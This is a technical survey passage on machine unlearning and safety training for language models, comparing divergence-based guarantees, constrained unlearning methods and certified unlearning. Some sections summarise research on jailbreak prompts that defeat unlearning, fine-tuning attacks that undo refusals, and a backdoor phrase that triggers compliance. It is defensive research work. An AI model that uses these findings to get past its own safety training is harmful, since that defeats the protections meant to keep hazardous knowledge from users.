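Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models check requests for malicious intent before answering. They find that the average KL divergence from the trained to the base model at each position stays high throughout responses on safety data but very low on general data. A developer would want the same from unlearning, with large changes on hazardous prompts and small ones elsewhere. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score also rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on mathematics, coding and knowledge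 tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8.

Suppressing harmful output doesn't require high divergence at every token. Removing it completely takes only 0.69 nats, even if the original model produces it half the time, whereas 0.1 nats per token would add up to 100 nats over a 1,000-token response. Most of that divergence would come from the model writing a different kind of reasoning. Even a low average on general data can add up over a long response, since 0.001 nats per token becomes 10 nats over a 10,000-token reasoning trace.

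### Why the first tokens change most

Qi and colleagues suggested that training gives models little reason to change later tokens. People who write example refusals don't begin them with harmful text, and in reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from. Like reinforcement learning, KL(Q‖P) weights prefixes by how often the updated model writes them, so it is insensitive to behaviour after "Sure".

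Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a more exact version. The training gradient at each position equals the covariance between the expected harm given the text so far and the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make the chosen token more likely. If every next token leaves the expected harm the same, the covariance is zero and training changes nothing at that position. For example, once an answer has given complete instructions, no closing sentence affects whether it is harmful. Similarly, the update with the least divergence doesn't change a token's probability if that token doesn't alter the chance of a harmless ending.

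In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the base model's existing ability to continue a refusal. Given the first few words, the base model predicts the rest with high confidence, so it has little to learn from later tokens. They prove that if the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − a, the gradient of its predictions at those tokens is at most a constant times √(2a).

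Lyu and colleagues' measurements satisfy this condition only loosely. They tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. At that value, the bound is too loose to show that the gradient is small. They argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible, and treat the result as support for a weaker version of their assumption.

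*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives position a larger role. It argues that, whichever training method a developer uses, early tokens receive stronger gradients because they depend on less preceding text and influence every later prediction. The results of *ShallowDefend* suggest that position isn't the whole explanation, because the largest divergence there moved with the decision instead of staying at the start.

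### From token limits to response limits

A developer can limit the KL divergence of a whole response by capping the sum of its per-token limits. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which aims to reduce copying of copyrighted text, sets a limit for each step that the KL divergence from a safe model may not exceed after any prefix. If these limits sum to at most K, the chain rule ensures that the whole response diverges by at most K.

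Limiting each token's divergence is stricter than limiting the total, because each limit must hold even after prefixes that almost never occur. In the two-step example, the smallest total divergence that fully suppresses harmful output is 0.315 nats, but that update diverges by 2.30 nats after "Sure". The limits for the two steps would therefore have to sum to 0.220 + 2.30 = 2.52 nats, eight times the update's total divergence. If a developer splits a total of 0.315 nats equally between the two steps, harmful output can fall only from 27% to about 5%. Nearly half of the total then goes unused, since the updated model rarely says "Sure".

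*Sparse but Critical* proves a bound that counts only some of the tokens. It concerns text generated by switching between a primary model and a target model. At each prefix, the procedure computes the KL divergence from the primary to the target. If this exceeds a threshold τ, the next token comes from the target, and otherwise from the primary. Then

KL(mixed‖target) ≤ τ × (expected number of tokens taken from the primary).

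Tokens taken from the target add nothing, because the mixed and target models agree at those steps. Every other token adds at most τ.

Suppose the primary is the original model, the target is a hazard-free model, and 180 of a response's 200 tokens come from the primary. With τ = 0.01, the bound on the whole response's divergence is 1.8 nats. If the hazard-free model gives harmful instructions in one of every 10,000 responses, the mixed model could give them in up to 26% of responses and stay within that bound. For the bound to guarantee a rate of at most 0.1%, it would have to be 0.0014 nats, which requires a τ of about 0.000008.

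The actual divergence may be far smaller than the bound. *Sparse but Critical* also gives an exact version, in which the average divergence at the unswitched steps replaces the threshold τ, and notes that this average is typically much lower than τ when the models are already close. A developer can estimate the average by sampling from the mixed model, but unlike the threshold, an average estimated on some prompts doesn't hold for others.

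The team's own experiments used Jensen–Shannon divergence to decide when to switch, which makes it less direct to convert a per-token limit into a limit on the whole response. The exact sum uses a skewed version of the divergence, with weights that depend on how likely each model was to produce the prefix. A threshold on the ordinary version, which is easier to compute, therefore doesn't give the same guarantee.

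## Separate limits for hazardous and benign prompts

A limit on divergence blocks suppression only on the prompts it covers. A developer who wants a model to stop explaining how to make nerve agents has no reason to keep its answers to that question close to the original ones. The developer can instead promise low harm on hazardous prompts and closeness on benign ones:

- for every hazardous prompt x, Q(H|x) ≤ ε, and
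- for every benign prompt x, the divergence between Q(·|x) and P(·|x) is at most k,

where Q(·|x) is the updated model's distribution over responses to x. Any of the earlier measures can serve as the divergence. The removal floor and preservation ceiling of Allouah and colleagues have a similar form, but they apply to training data.

### Why both limits can hold at once

A language model has a separate distribution over responses for each prompt, and probability theory doesn't require these distributions to be related. The floors derived so far connect Q(H|x) to P(H|x) for the same x, so a closeness limit on a question about pasta doesn't restrict how the model responds to a question about nerve agents.

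The two limits are compatible. Let Q equal P on every benign prompt, and let Q be P conditioned on the response being harmless on every hazardous prompt. Then the divergence on benign prompts and the probability of harmful output on hazardous prompts are both zero.

This construction assumes that every prompt belongs to one group, that the developer can tell which one, and that the model can change its answers to one group without changing its answers to the other. Each assumption can fail. The guarantee also applies to every prompt, whereas developers usually measure averages.

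### Average limits and worst-case limits

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is hazardous, and the original model gives harmful answers to such prompts with probability 0.999. Removing the harmful answers completely requires a KL(Q‖P) of at least 6.9 nats on each hazardous prompt, but this adds only 0.0007 nats to the average over all prompts. A developer can therefore promise an average divergence of at most 0.001 nats and still remove all the harmful answers.

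The same promise gives very little protection, because it lets the model change by 10 nats on each hazardous prompt if its responses to all other prompts stay the same, and the change may be for the worse. Ten nats is enough to turn a harmful answer that the original model gave once in 22,000 responses into the only answer the updated model gives.

An average limit can also allow unlearning to damage responses to benign prompts. If the original model names the right antidote in 30% of its responses to a question, removing that answer completely produces a divergence of 0.36 nats on that prompt. An average limit of 0.001 nats would allow this on one prompt in 360.

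A limit on the average divergence also implies a weaker limit on groups of prompts. Since KL divergence is never negative, if the average over all prompts is B, the average within a group that makes up a share s of them is at most B/s. With B = 0.001, at most 1% of prompts can have a divergence above 0.1 nats. But these shares are based on the mix of prompts that the developer assumed, and an attacker asks hazardous questions far more often than once in 10,000 prompts.

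Averaging weakens the limit on harm in the same way. If the probability of harmful output averages 0.01% over hazardous prompts, the probability could still be 10% on one prompt in 1,000. Only a worst-case limit rules this out, and a developer can't establish one by testing a sample of prompts.

### Prompts that belong to both groups

Many questions about dangerous subjects have harmless uses. Suppose someone asks how nerve agents affect the body, and the original model adds production details in 5% of its responses. The developer wants to remove those details and leave the other 95% of responses unchanged.

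Whether the production details can be removed completely depends on which closeness limit applies. A two-sided log-ratio limit of 0.1 keeps them in at least 4.5% of responses. A limit of 0.1 on increases alone allows complete removal, because removing them makes each remaining response only about 1.05 times as likely as before.

Separate limits do not solve the problem when the same answer to the same prompt can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A pharmacologist and an attacker, for example, might type the same question and want the same paragraph. If the original model gives that paragraph 60% of the time, a two-sided limit of 0.1 requires the updated model to give it at least 54% of the time, while the limit on harm requires a probability of at most ε. No model can meet both limits, because it has only one distribution for that prompt. The developer has to decide whether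 the paragraph belongs in H, or distinguish the two people by something outside the question, such as a verified account.

Even prompts that are clearly benign occasionally lead to harmful text, so they cause a milder version of the same difficulty. Suppose again that one prompt in 10,000 is hazardous, but this time the original model responds to hazardous prompts with harmful output with probability 0.2, and to benign prompts once in 100,000 responses. A million prompts then produce about 20 harmful responses to hazardous prompts and 10 to benign ones. Perfect suppression on hazardous prompts removes the 20, but a two-sided limit of 0.1 on benign prompts preserves at least nine of the other 10. A slack of 0.00001 on each benign prompt would let the developer remove these too.

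### Misclassified prompts

A developer has to sort prompts into groups before training or during use, and will make mistakes. Let m be the share of hazardous prompts that end up among the benign ones. On these prompts the two-sided closeness limit applies, so harmful output keeps a probability of at least e^(−k) · p. Even with perfect suppression everywhere else, the average over hazardous prompts is at least

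m · e^(−k) · p.

The table uses p = 0.2 and k = 0.1. Its last column assumes that an attacker tries 20 wordings and that the classification misses each one independently.

| Share missed, m | Least average harmful-output probability | Chance that at least one of 20 wordings gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.018 | 88% |
| 1% | 0.0018 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.00018 | 2% |

To bring the average probability of harmful output down to 0.0001, the developer can miss at most one hazardous prompt in about 1,800. This average understates the risk, because each missed prompt still has at least an 18% chance of producing harmful output, and an attacker who finds one can keep using it.

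Attackers look for such prompts deliberately. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, trained a conventional unlearning baseline to make 40,000 harmful examples less likely while learning from medical data. On Llama-3.2-1B, the baseline reduced the share of successful attacks to 0% on two sets of plainly worded harmful questions. When the researchers combined the questions with 20 kinds of jailbreak prompt that the model hadn't seen in training, 21% and 23% of attacks succeeded. On OLMo-2-7B, about 42% did, compared with 27% to 29% before any training. (Training on the medical data alone had raised the figure to about 46%.)

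Their explanation is that jailbreak wording moves the model's internal representation of a harmful question towards those of ordinary prompts, out of the region where unlearning took effect. The evidence is a two-dimensional projection of the final layer's activations. Such projections can distort distances, but this one fits the gap in results between the plain and reworded questions.

When hazardous prompts are rare, false alarms outnumber missed hazardous prompts. Suppose a classifier catches every hazardous prompt but also flags 1% of benign ones. If one prompt in 10,000 is hazardous, 99% of the flagged prompts are benign. How much these false alarms matter depends on what the model does with flagged prompts. Refusing them all would take away many useful answers. Discarding only harmful drafts would barely change the distribution of responses to benign prompts, because harmful responses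 to them were already very rare.

### Changes that spread through shared parameters

A model uses the same parameters to answer all prompts, so an update that changes its answers to hazardous prompts can also change its answers to benign ones. Let g_f be the gradient of the forgetting loss, which training reduces to remove hazardous knowledge, and let g_r be the gradient of the loss on benign examples. A gradient descent step on the forgetting loss with a small learning rate η lowers that loss by about η|g_f|² and changes the benign loss by about −η g_f · g_r. To a first approximation, the benign loss stays the same only if the gradients are perpendicular, and it rises if their dot product is negative.

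In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) looked for signs of this conflict in the text of unlearning benchmarks. In the News part of MUSE, a benchmark of real documents, the forget and retain sets both consist of BBC articles. The two sets' word frequencies have a cosine similarity of 0.957, where 1 means identical proportions, compared with 0.391 for the Books part, which uses Harry Potter material. All six unlearning methods that hadn't collapsed on Books got a lower combined score for forgetting and retention on News.

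Overlap is probably only part of the reason. Even a model retrained without the forget set scored lower on News (0.660) than on Books (0.739). The paper's method also outperformed every baseline on a privacy benchmark whose two sets shared the largest proportion of names. Word overlap is, moreover, a crude substitute for the parameter overlap that the gradient calculation concerns.

### Capping the loss on retained data

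Many unlearning methods add a forgetting loss and a retention loss with fixed weights, which leaves the amount of damage to the retained data uncontrolled. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, turn retention into a constraint. They minimise the forgetting loss subject to

average retain loss of Q ≤ (1 + α) × average retain loss of P,

with α set by the developer. The retain loss is the ordinary log-loss on the answers in the retain set.

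Their forgetting loss is computed from logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. For each answer token in the forget set, the loss is the squared gap between the largest logit and the mean logit. It reaches zero only when the model assigns every token the same probability.

Training uses a weight λ on the retain loss, and proceeds as follows.

1. During a warm-up period, keep λ fixed and train on the forgetting loss plus λ times the retain loss.
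2. After that, follow each training step by comparing the retain loss on the current batch with the cap.
3. If the loss exceeds the cap, raise λ in proportion to the excess. If it is below the cap, lower λ, but never below zero.

When the retain loss is below its limit, λ can fall to zero, and training then concentrates on forgetting. This alternation is called a primal-dual method, where λ is the dual variable.

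The theory behind the procedure assumes that the losses are convex over a convex class of models and that at least one model stays strictly under the cap. The original model does whenever α is positive. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that convexity may not hold for real networks with finitely many parameters, and the algorithm checks the loss only on small batches. It therefore pushes the model towards the cap without guaranteeing that the finished model will stay within it.

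A model can stay within the cap without being close to the original. The rise in retain loss equals KL(P‖Q) only if the original model generated the answers in the retain set. Otherwise, a model can satisfy the constraint by fitting the retain set better while changing its behaviour in other ways. The cap can also be loose for long answers. For example, if the original loss is 1 nat per token, α = 0.1 allows an increase of 20 nats over 200 tokens.

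The experiments suggest that the method changed more than the knowledge it was meant to remove. On TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, it made Llama 3.1 8B forget 10% of the authors. The model's forgetting score rose from 0.013 to 0.960 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its utility score rose from 0.628 to 0.725, an apparent improvement. On MUSE News, the method reduced Llama 2 7B's retained-knowledge score from 0.555 to 0.397. A simpler baseline that adds the two losses with fixed weights kept a score of 0.482 but forgot slightly less.

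The forgetting score of 0.960 is also well above the 0.693 of a model retrained without those authors. Pushing predictions towards a uniform distribution makes answers about forgotten authors incoherent, and a language-model judge gave the unlearned model a lower fluency score than the retrained one. A uniform distribution is also far from most predictions. If the original model gave one token a probability of 0.99 and spread the rest evenly, changing to a uniform distribution would add about 4.6 nats of divergence at that position alone. The split guarantee permits such a large change on hazardous prompts, but it would be a harmful mistake on a benign prompt that the training affected by accident.

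### Repairing the model before each forgetting step

BLADE, the method of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, also puts a cap on the retain loss. It adds a repair stage and a forgetting loss that stops acting once the model is uncertain enough. The loss for one token is

max(0, τ ln V − entropy of the model's prediction),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, ln V is the largest possible entropy, and τ is 0.7 in the experiments. Once the entropy of a prediction reaches 70% of the maximum, the loss is zero and that token has no further effect on training.

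The method trains LoRA adapters, small added matrices that leave the original weights untouched. Each round has three stages.

1. Take three training steps on retained data to repair damage from the previous round.
2. Take one step that combines the forgetting loss, λ times the amount by which the retain loss exceeds its cap, and a quadratic penalty on any excess. The retain loss comes from a fresh batch.
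3. Raise λ if the retain loss exceeded the cap. Otherwise lower it, at a tenth of the rate.

The slow decrease is meant to keep the model from alternating between forgetting and repair. The researchers describe the added protection after a violation as permanent, but the update rule lets it fade gradually.

The cap is a multiple of the initial retain loss. The multiple is 3.2 for MUSE and for KnowUndo, a benchmark of copyrighted and private text. If the initial loss were 0.1 nats per token, this cap would allow the typical probability of a correct token to fall from 90% to 73%. For TOFU, the multiple is 0.85, so the retain loss must fall below its initial level. Neither cap guarantees that the model stays near the original.

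As in the primal-dual method, training encourages the constraint to hold but doesn't guarantee it. Training typically exceeds the cap for a while before λ grows enough to correct it, and the algorithm doesn't check the finished model on all retained data. The constraint still has a large effect on retained knowledge. On MUSE Books, switching off λ and the quadratic penalty lowered the retained-knowledge score from 0.658 to 0.092, even though the repair steps continued. Removing the repair steps lowered it only to 0.631. Training all the weights instead of the adapters lowered it to 0.306, which suggests that restricting the update limits how far the damage spreads.

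On MUSE Books, BLADE had a combined score of 0.818, compared with 0.753 for the best baseline and 0.600 for the primal-dual method. On News, the primal-dual method scored higher than BLADE, 0.577 to 0.544. But its score dropped to 0.005 with a forget set four times as large, and to about 0.02 after two successive rounds of unlearning. BLADE's score stayed between 0.523 and 0.552 in those tests.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues have not tested BLADE on removing a whole domain such as hazardous biology, where the forget and retain material may overlap more. They found that BLADE performed worse when an attacker could fine-tune the unlearned model on the original forget data.

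### Tightening the limit on risky prompts

*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* and *BLADE* limit average loss, whereas the split guarantee calls for a separate limit on each benign prompt. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the strength of a KL penalty from one example to another, although their purpose is to stop ordinary fine-tuning from making a safe model dangerous. For each example or batch, they minimise

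(1 − β) × log-loss on the training answer + β × KL(Q‖P),

where β grows with an estimate of risk between 0 and 1. One version of the method gets the estimate from the model's internal activations before it writes an answer. Another asks a separate language model to judge the answers.

Their theory treats this penalty as a KL budget for each example. Dividing the objective by 1 − β leaves its minimum in the same place and gives the KL term a weight of β/(1 − β). Raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 raises that weight from 0.11 to 9, which corresponds to a much smaller budget. The penalty and the budget are equivalent only for one example at a time. In training, all examples share the same parameters, and nobody sets the budgets or checks that the model stays within them, so this penalty also encourages the model to limit its divergence without enforcing a limit.

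The penalty is strongest on risky prompts, which makes sense because the reference model already refuses most of them, but unlearning needs the reverse. If the reference model gives harmful output 0.3% of the time, a limit of 0.01 nats on KL(Q‖P) keeps the trained model's rate to at most about 1.4%. If the reference model gave harmful output 90% of the time, the same limit would keep the trained model's rate above 85%. A developer could adapt the method to unlearning by making the penalty strong on benign prompts and weak on hazardous ones, but Goel and colleagues did not test this.

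Ordinary fine-tuning on 300 harmful question-answer pairs raised the attack success rate to about 97% in all five safety-trained models. With the adaptive penalty, the rate was between 1.7% and 9.1%, close to the original rates. A baseline with fixed regularisation also kept the rate between 4.3% and 14%, so most of the protection doesn't depend on adapting the penalty.

Adapting the penalty helped more against a backdoor, a phrase the model has been trained to treat as a signal to comply. When the prompt contained the phrase, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 92% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 21% with fixed regularisation and 4% with the adaptive penalty.

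Goel and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that inaccurate risk estimates reduce the method's performance by at most a constant times their average error. This error is averaged over training examples, so it can be small even if the estimates for a few hazardous examples are badly wrong.

### Specifying only what to keep

Nobody can list every hazardous prompt, and Sasaki and colleagues avoid the need to do so. Their method, Exclusive Unlearning, takes a set of material to keep and tries to make the model forget everything else. The model generates varied text, and training makes its predictions on that text more uniform while also fitting them to the retained data. The objective is

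λ × average log-probability of the model's own text + (1 − λ) × log-loss on the retained data.

Apart from a constant, the average log-probability equals the KL divergence from the model to a uniform distribution over texts of the same length, so lowering it pushes the model towards random output. Because the weights λ and 1 − λ stay fixed during training, the method has no constraint, and the loss on retained data can rise if the forgetting term outweighs it. During use, an additional check detects nearly uniform predictions and returns a fixed refusal, so the safety results depend on both this check and the trained model.

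The researchers chose medical instructions as the domain to retain. On Llama-3.2-1B, jailbreak success fell from 52.5% and 51.1% on the two test sets to 0.0% and 0.3%, while average accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions went from 36.7% to 36.1%. Disguising a harmful question as an ordinary one no longer works, because the model has been trained to forget ordinary questions too.

Other abilities declined accordingly. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71.3% to 0.4%, and its score on MMLU fell from 44.2% to 23.1%, close to chance. Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method only for specialised models. The forgetting was also fragile, since fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instructions raised the attack success rate to about 40%.

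The boundary problem remains for questions close to the retained domain. Many of the general prompts that forgetting did not affect were about health and biology. Those prompts were harmless, and the harmful questions in the tests were far from medicine in the model's representation. Questions about toxins or pathogens may be much closer to it, so a developer who keeps medical knowledge would have to test them separately.

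## The original model or a hazard-free model as the reference

A limit on harm specifies how rare harmful output must be on a hazardous prompt, but not what the model should output instead. Using a hazard-free model, R, as the reference specifies this too, since the model should respond as R would. A small divergence from R on such a prompt means the model behaves much like one without the hazardous knowledge, whereas a small divergence from the original model means it behaves much as it did before unlearning.

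Suppose the original model gives nerve-agent instructions in 20% of its responses to a prompt, and the hazard-free model gives them in 0.001%. A tight two-sided limit around P keeps the updated model's rate close to 20%, while the same limit around R keeps it close to 0.001%. With slack, closeness to R gives

Q(H) ≤ e^k · R(H) + δ,

where δ has to be small compared with the target.

### The price of staying close to both

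A developer might want to promise that the update lost nothing the original model did, and also that harmful output is now as rare as in R. These are the limits D∞(P‖Q) ≤ k₁ and D∞(Q‖R) ≤ k₂. Applying one after the other to H gives

P(H) ≤ e^(k₁) · Q(H) ≤ e^(k₁ + k₂) · R(H),

and therefore

k₁ + k₂ ≥ ln(P(H)/R(H)).

With the rates above, the two limits must add up to at least ln 20,000 ≈ 9.9, and the developer can choose only how to divide that total between them.

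| Limit on losing P's answers, k₁ | Limit on exceeding R, k₂ | Harmful-output probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 18% |
| 2.3 | 7.6 | 2% |
| 4.95 | 4.95 | 0.14% |
| 7.6 | 2.3 | 0.01% |
| 9.8 | 0.1 | 0.0011% |

An equal split is a poor compromise because harmful output remains 141 times as common as in R, and any of the original model's good answers may become 141 times rarer.

The argument works for every set of responses, so k₁ + k₂ must be at least D∞(P‖R). Differences between P and R on harmless responses can push this minimum above 9.9. A total of exactly D∞(P‖R) is always enough, because e^(−k₁) · P(y) then never exceeds e^(k₂) · R(y). The first expression sums to at most one over all responses and the second to at least one, so some distribution Q fits between them.

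KL limits can't be added in this way, and they can hide the conflict. If an updated model Q gives the instructions 2% of the time, KL(P‖Q) can be 0.30 nats and KL(Q‖R) 0.13, a total of 0.43, even though KL(P‖R) is 1.80. Q still produces harmful output 2,000 times as often as R, although both of its divergences look small.

Two limits on increases are much easier to combine. Suppose the developer promises that no response is more than e^k times as likely under Q as it is under either P or R. Such a Q exists if e^k times the overlap of P and R is at least one, where the overlap is the sum over all responses of the smaller of the two probabilities. If the models differ only in how often they give harmful responses, the overlap is 0.8 and a k of 0.223 is enough. Harmful output is then at most 1.25 times as common as in R. However, these limits don't guarantee that Q keeps the original model's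 answers. The overlap may also be far below 0.8, because two separately trained models can word a long answer very differently. With an overlap of one in a million, k would have to be at least 13.8.

### What certified unlearning compares

So far R has been a single model, but retraining doesn't produce one fixed result. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so each run gives a different model. Certified unlearning therefore compares two distributions over models. In the relaxed definition by Guo and colleagues, for every set of models M,

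Pr[unlearned model in M] ≤ e^k · Pr[retrained model in M] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. The condition applies to every training set and every example that someone might delete from it. With δ = 0, it is a two-sided limit on the maximum divergence between the two distributions of models.

Guo and colleagues meet this definition for linear models with a convex loss. During the original training, they add a random linear term to the loss, which shifts the final weights unpredictably. To delete an example, they take one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to move the weights close to those that are best without that example. They can bound the remaining error, and the random shift masks it. For squared-error loss, the step reaches those weights exactly, so the certificate has k = 0 and needs no noise.

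Deleting examples one after another increases the bound on the miss in proportion to the number deleted. If the noise stays the same, k in the version without slack also grows in proportion. A procedure that needs a k of 0.0001 for one example would need about 2.4 for the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set.

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) extends the definition to long sequences of additions and deletions. After each request, the procedure resumes gradient descent from the previous model on the edited data, then adds Gaussian noise to the weights before the developer publishes them. The basic guarantee covers only the published model. The developer may keep the noise-free weights as a secret starting point for the next request, and an observer who saw them might easily tell them from retrained ones. If the developer keeps only the noisy weights, the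 guarantee covers everything saved, which Neel and colleagues call perfect unlearning.

Their proofs also require a convex loss. Language models don't have one, so neither result certifies unlearning in a language model.

### From trained models to sampled responses

A certificate about models still has consequences for what they write. Let θ be a model drawn from either procedure, and θ(H) its harmful-output probability on some prompt. For any threshold t, the models with θ(H) above t form a set, so the certificate applies to it. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the probability that it exceeds t, averaged over all t from 0 to 1. Averaging the certificate over t therefore gives

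average θ(H) after unlearning ≤ e^k · (average θ(H) after retraining) + δ.

This is an instance of post-processing. Sampling a response is a further random step applied to the model, so the data-processing inequality covers it.

The averages are taken over training runs, but users deal with one released model. Suppose one retraining run in 10,000 produces a model that gives the instructions 10% of the time, and all the others produce models that never give them. The average rate after retraining is 0.001%. With k = 0.1 and no slack, the average rate after unlearning is at most 0.0011%, but if the developer happens to release a bad model, it will give users the instructions 10% of the time.

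The certificate does limit how likely this is. Retraining produces a model with a rate of 10% or more once in 10,000 runs, so unlearning produces one at most 1.1 times in 10,000. Slack weakens the limit, because a procedure that returned the original model unchanged with probability δ, and otherwise retrained from scratch, would still satisfy the definition.

### The case for retraining as the standard

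Post-processing includes attacks as well as sampling. An attacker might try a thousand jailbreak prompts and keep the best, prefill the model's answer, or fine-tune the model on hazardous text before questioning it. Each attack takes the released model as its input, so its probability of success is at most e^k times what it would be against a retrained model, plus δ, again averaged over training runs. The developer doesn't have to foresee the attack, define H or find a reliable judge. A limit on how often the unmodified model gives harmful responses has none of these advantages, which is the best reason to prefer retraining as the standard.

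The protection no longer holds if the attacker can compare the released model with something else. Neel and colleagues cite work showing that someone who sees a model both before and after a deletion may find it easier to infer whose data was deleted, even when the deletion procedure satisfies a standard guarantee. With hazardous knowledge the problem is simpler, because anyone who has a copy of the original model can ask that model for the knowledge.

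Retraining also requires deciding what to leave out, and Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show why this is hard. A developer who removes every copyrighted picture of the character they can find may still miss pictures of people in Spiderman costumes, while removing comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would discard far too much. Nerve agents pose the same problem because they share much of their chemistry with pesticides.

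Some methods give the same guarantee as retraining with less compute, but they usually require a particular training procedure from the start. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can apply them to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B.

### Removing examples or removing a behaviour

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that research on unlearning has confused two goals that have different reference models. Untraining removes the influence of the examples in the forget set, so its reference is a model retrained without those examples. Unlearning, in their stricter use of the word, removes a behaviour or concept that the forget set only illustrates, so its reference is a model retrained without any example of that behaviour or concept. The two goals are the same when the forget set contains every relevant training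 example.

They illustrate the difference with a model that has learned to recognise shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without these three examples still recognises the two circles, because the training data contains many other circles, but fails on the star, because there are few other stars. Untraining should reproduce exactly this result, while unlearning the concept "circle or star" should make the model fail on all circles and stars.

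The effect of untraining therefore depends on how far the model memorised the forget set. The paper uses an existing measure of memorisation, the probability that a model predicts an example correctly when the example is in the training data minus the probability when it isn't. If this difference is close to zero for every example in the forget set and the examples barely affect other predictions, the correct way to untrain them is to leave the model unchanged.

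A certificate based on the wrong reference model can prevent a developer from removing hazardous knowledge. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 documents on nerve agents and the developer has found 500 of them. Retraining without those 500 might produce a reference model R that gives harmful instructions 19% of the time, compared with 20% for the original model P. A certificate with k = 0.1 then requires an average rate of at least 17.2% after unlearning, because the definition limits decreases relative to R as well as increases. Staying close to this R therefore preserves almost as much harm as staying close to P.

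Differential privacy also implies that removing the behaviour would take a large change to the model, even though no single document mattered much. A model trained with differential privacy already meets the standard for certified removal of one record without being changed. But Triantafillou and colleagues note that the standard bound for several records multiplies k by the number of records. A k of 0.01 per record becomes 100 for 10,000 documents, which is too large to give any meaningful guarantee.

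The distinction also affects which tests make sense. A membership inference attack tests whether an example was in the training data. Its failure on the forget set is evidence of successful untraining, but the model may still retain knowledge of the subject from other documents. Triantafillou and colleagues also question whether negative preference optimisation has failed when probability moves to paraphrases. The method may have removed the specific answers, which is untraining, when researchers wanted it to remove their meaning.

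They cite experiments on corrupted training data as evidence that a method can succeed at one goal and fail at the other. Methods designed for developers who have identified all the corrupted examples failed catastrophically when the forget set contained only some of them.

Their definition of unlearning is deliberately a sketch, which leaves the measure of closeness open and assumes that an identifiable part of the training data is responsible for the behaviour. That assumption is plausible for a rare synthesis route, but they acknowledge that it fails for general abilities, which a model may learn from many kinds of example. Developers who work with someone else's pretrained model may not know whether its training data included their forget set.

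### The case for output guarantees

A developer who wants to keep users from obtaining hazardous instructions could drop the reference model and limit the output directly. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue for this in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They say people should prefer a model that saw their data but comes with a certificate that it won't reveal their private information over one that never saw the data but may still reveal that information.

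Their definition uses a function that marks each output as admissible or not. For hazardous knowledge, admissible can mean that the response answers the question correctly. The unlearned model must then satisfy two conditions:

- on questions drawn from the retained distribution, the output is admissible with probability at least 1 − α, and
- on questions drawn from the forget distribution, it is inadmissible with probability at least β.

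Setting β = 0.9999 limits the average probability of harmful output to 0.0001. The definition allows the updated model to differ from P and R by any amount. It fits hazardous knowledge well because correct answers are desirable on some questions and dangerous on others. It fits toxicity less well because a developer wants non-toxic output on every prompt, while the second condition requires inadmissible output on the forget distribution.

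An important advantage is that anyone with suitable test questions and a way to mark the answers can check how often a model gives harmful output, without knowing how the developer trained it. By contrast, a log of every training step may not prove that a developer trained without certain data. Alkhatib and colleagues cite a theorem that, under its assumptions, a developer can forge such a log, because different data can produce identical training steps.

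They also point out that unlearning papers commonly test a method by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, although unlearning was meant to avoid the cost of retraining.

Alkhatib and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that data-protection law may regulate the use of data regardless of what a model outputs, and they accept that this needs separate work on what the parameters reveal. The second is that someone must decide in advance what counts as harm, but they consider it better to state this openly than to leave it implicit in a reference model. The third is that the guarantee usually assumes test questions resemble those asked in use, an assumption that fails when attackers search for weaknesses. They call this manageable and point to statistical methods for shifted data. That seems optimistic for hazardous knowledge, because attackers deliberately choose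 prompts that differ from those developers tested.

### Close parameters and close distributions

Guo and colleagues define certified indistinguishability from a retrained model by comparing distributions over models. By the post-processing argument, any certificate that satisfies this definition limits the average rate of every kind of output relative to retraining. Alkhatib and colleagues adopt the same definition, so they are wrong to go further and claim that even certified indistinguishability gives no guarantee about output.

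Their evidence concerns a different property, the distance between two models' parameters. In the simplest example, a model multiplies its input by two numbers, a and b. When a is large, a slight change in b can change the output enormously. They also flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five pretrained image classifiers, changing the weights by at most 2% in relative terms. Accuracy dropped by 11.9% to 81.9%, and in the worst case the altered model disagreed with the original on 99% of images.

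These results show that models with close parameters can behave differently, but a certificate rules out such cases. If retraining almost never produces a model whose accuracy has collapsed, a certified procedure will produce one with probability at most about δ.

Two models can have very similar parameters and still be easy to tell apart. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight is non-zero only if a particular example was in the training data. An unlearning method that shrinks this weight to 0.001 brings the parameters very close to those of a retrained model, where the weight is exactly 0. But anyone who inspects the weight can tell the two models apart with certainty, so no finite k holds without slack.

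Noise can turn close parameters into close distributions. A bound that Neel and colleagues use for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to weights that differ by a distance d, gives

k = d²/(2σ²) + (d/σ) · √(2 ln(1/δ)).

For a distance of d = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, noise of σ = 0.01 gives k ≈ 0.53, while noise of σ = 0.0001 gives k ≈ 103. Only the larger noise gives a useful certificate at this distance, but more noise also makes the model less accurate.

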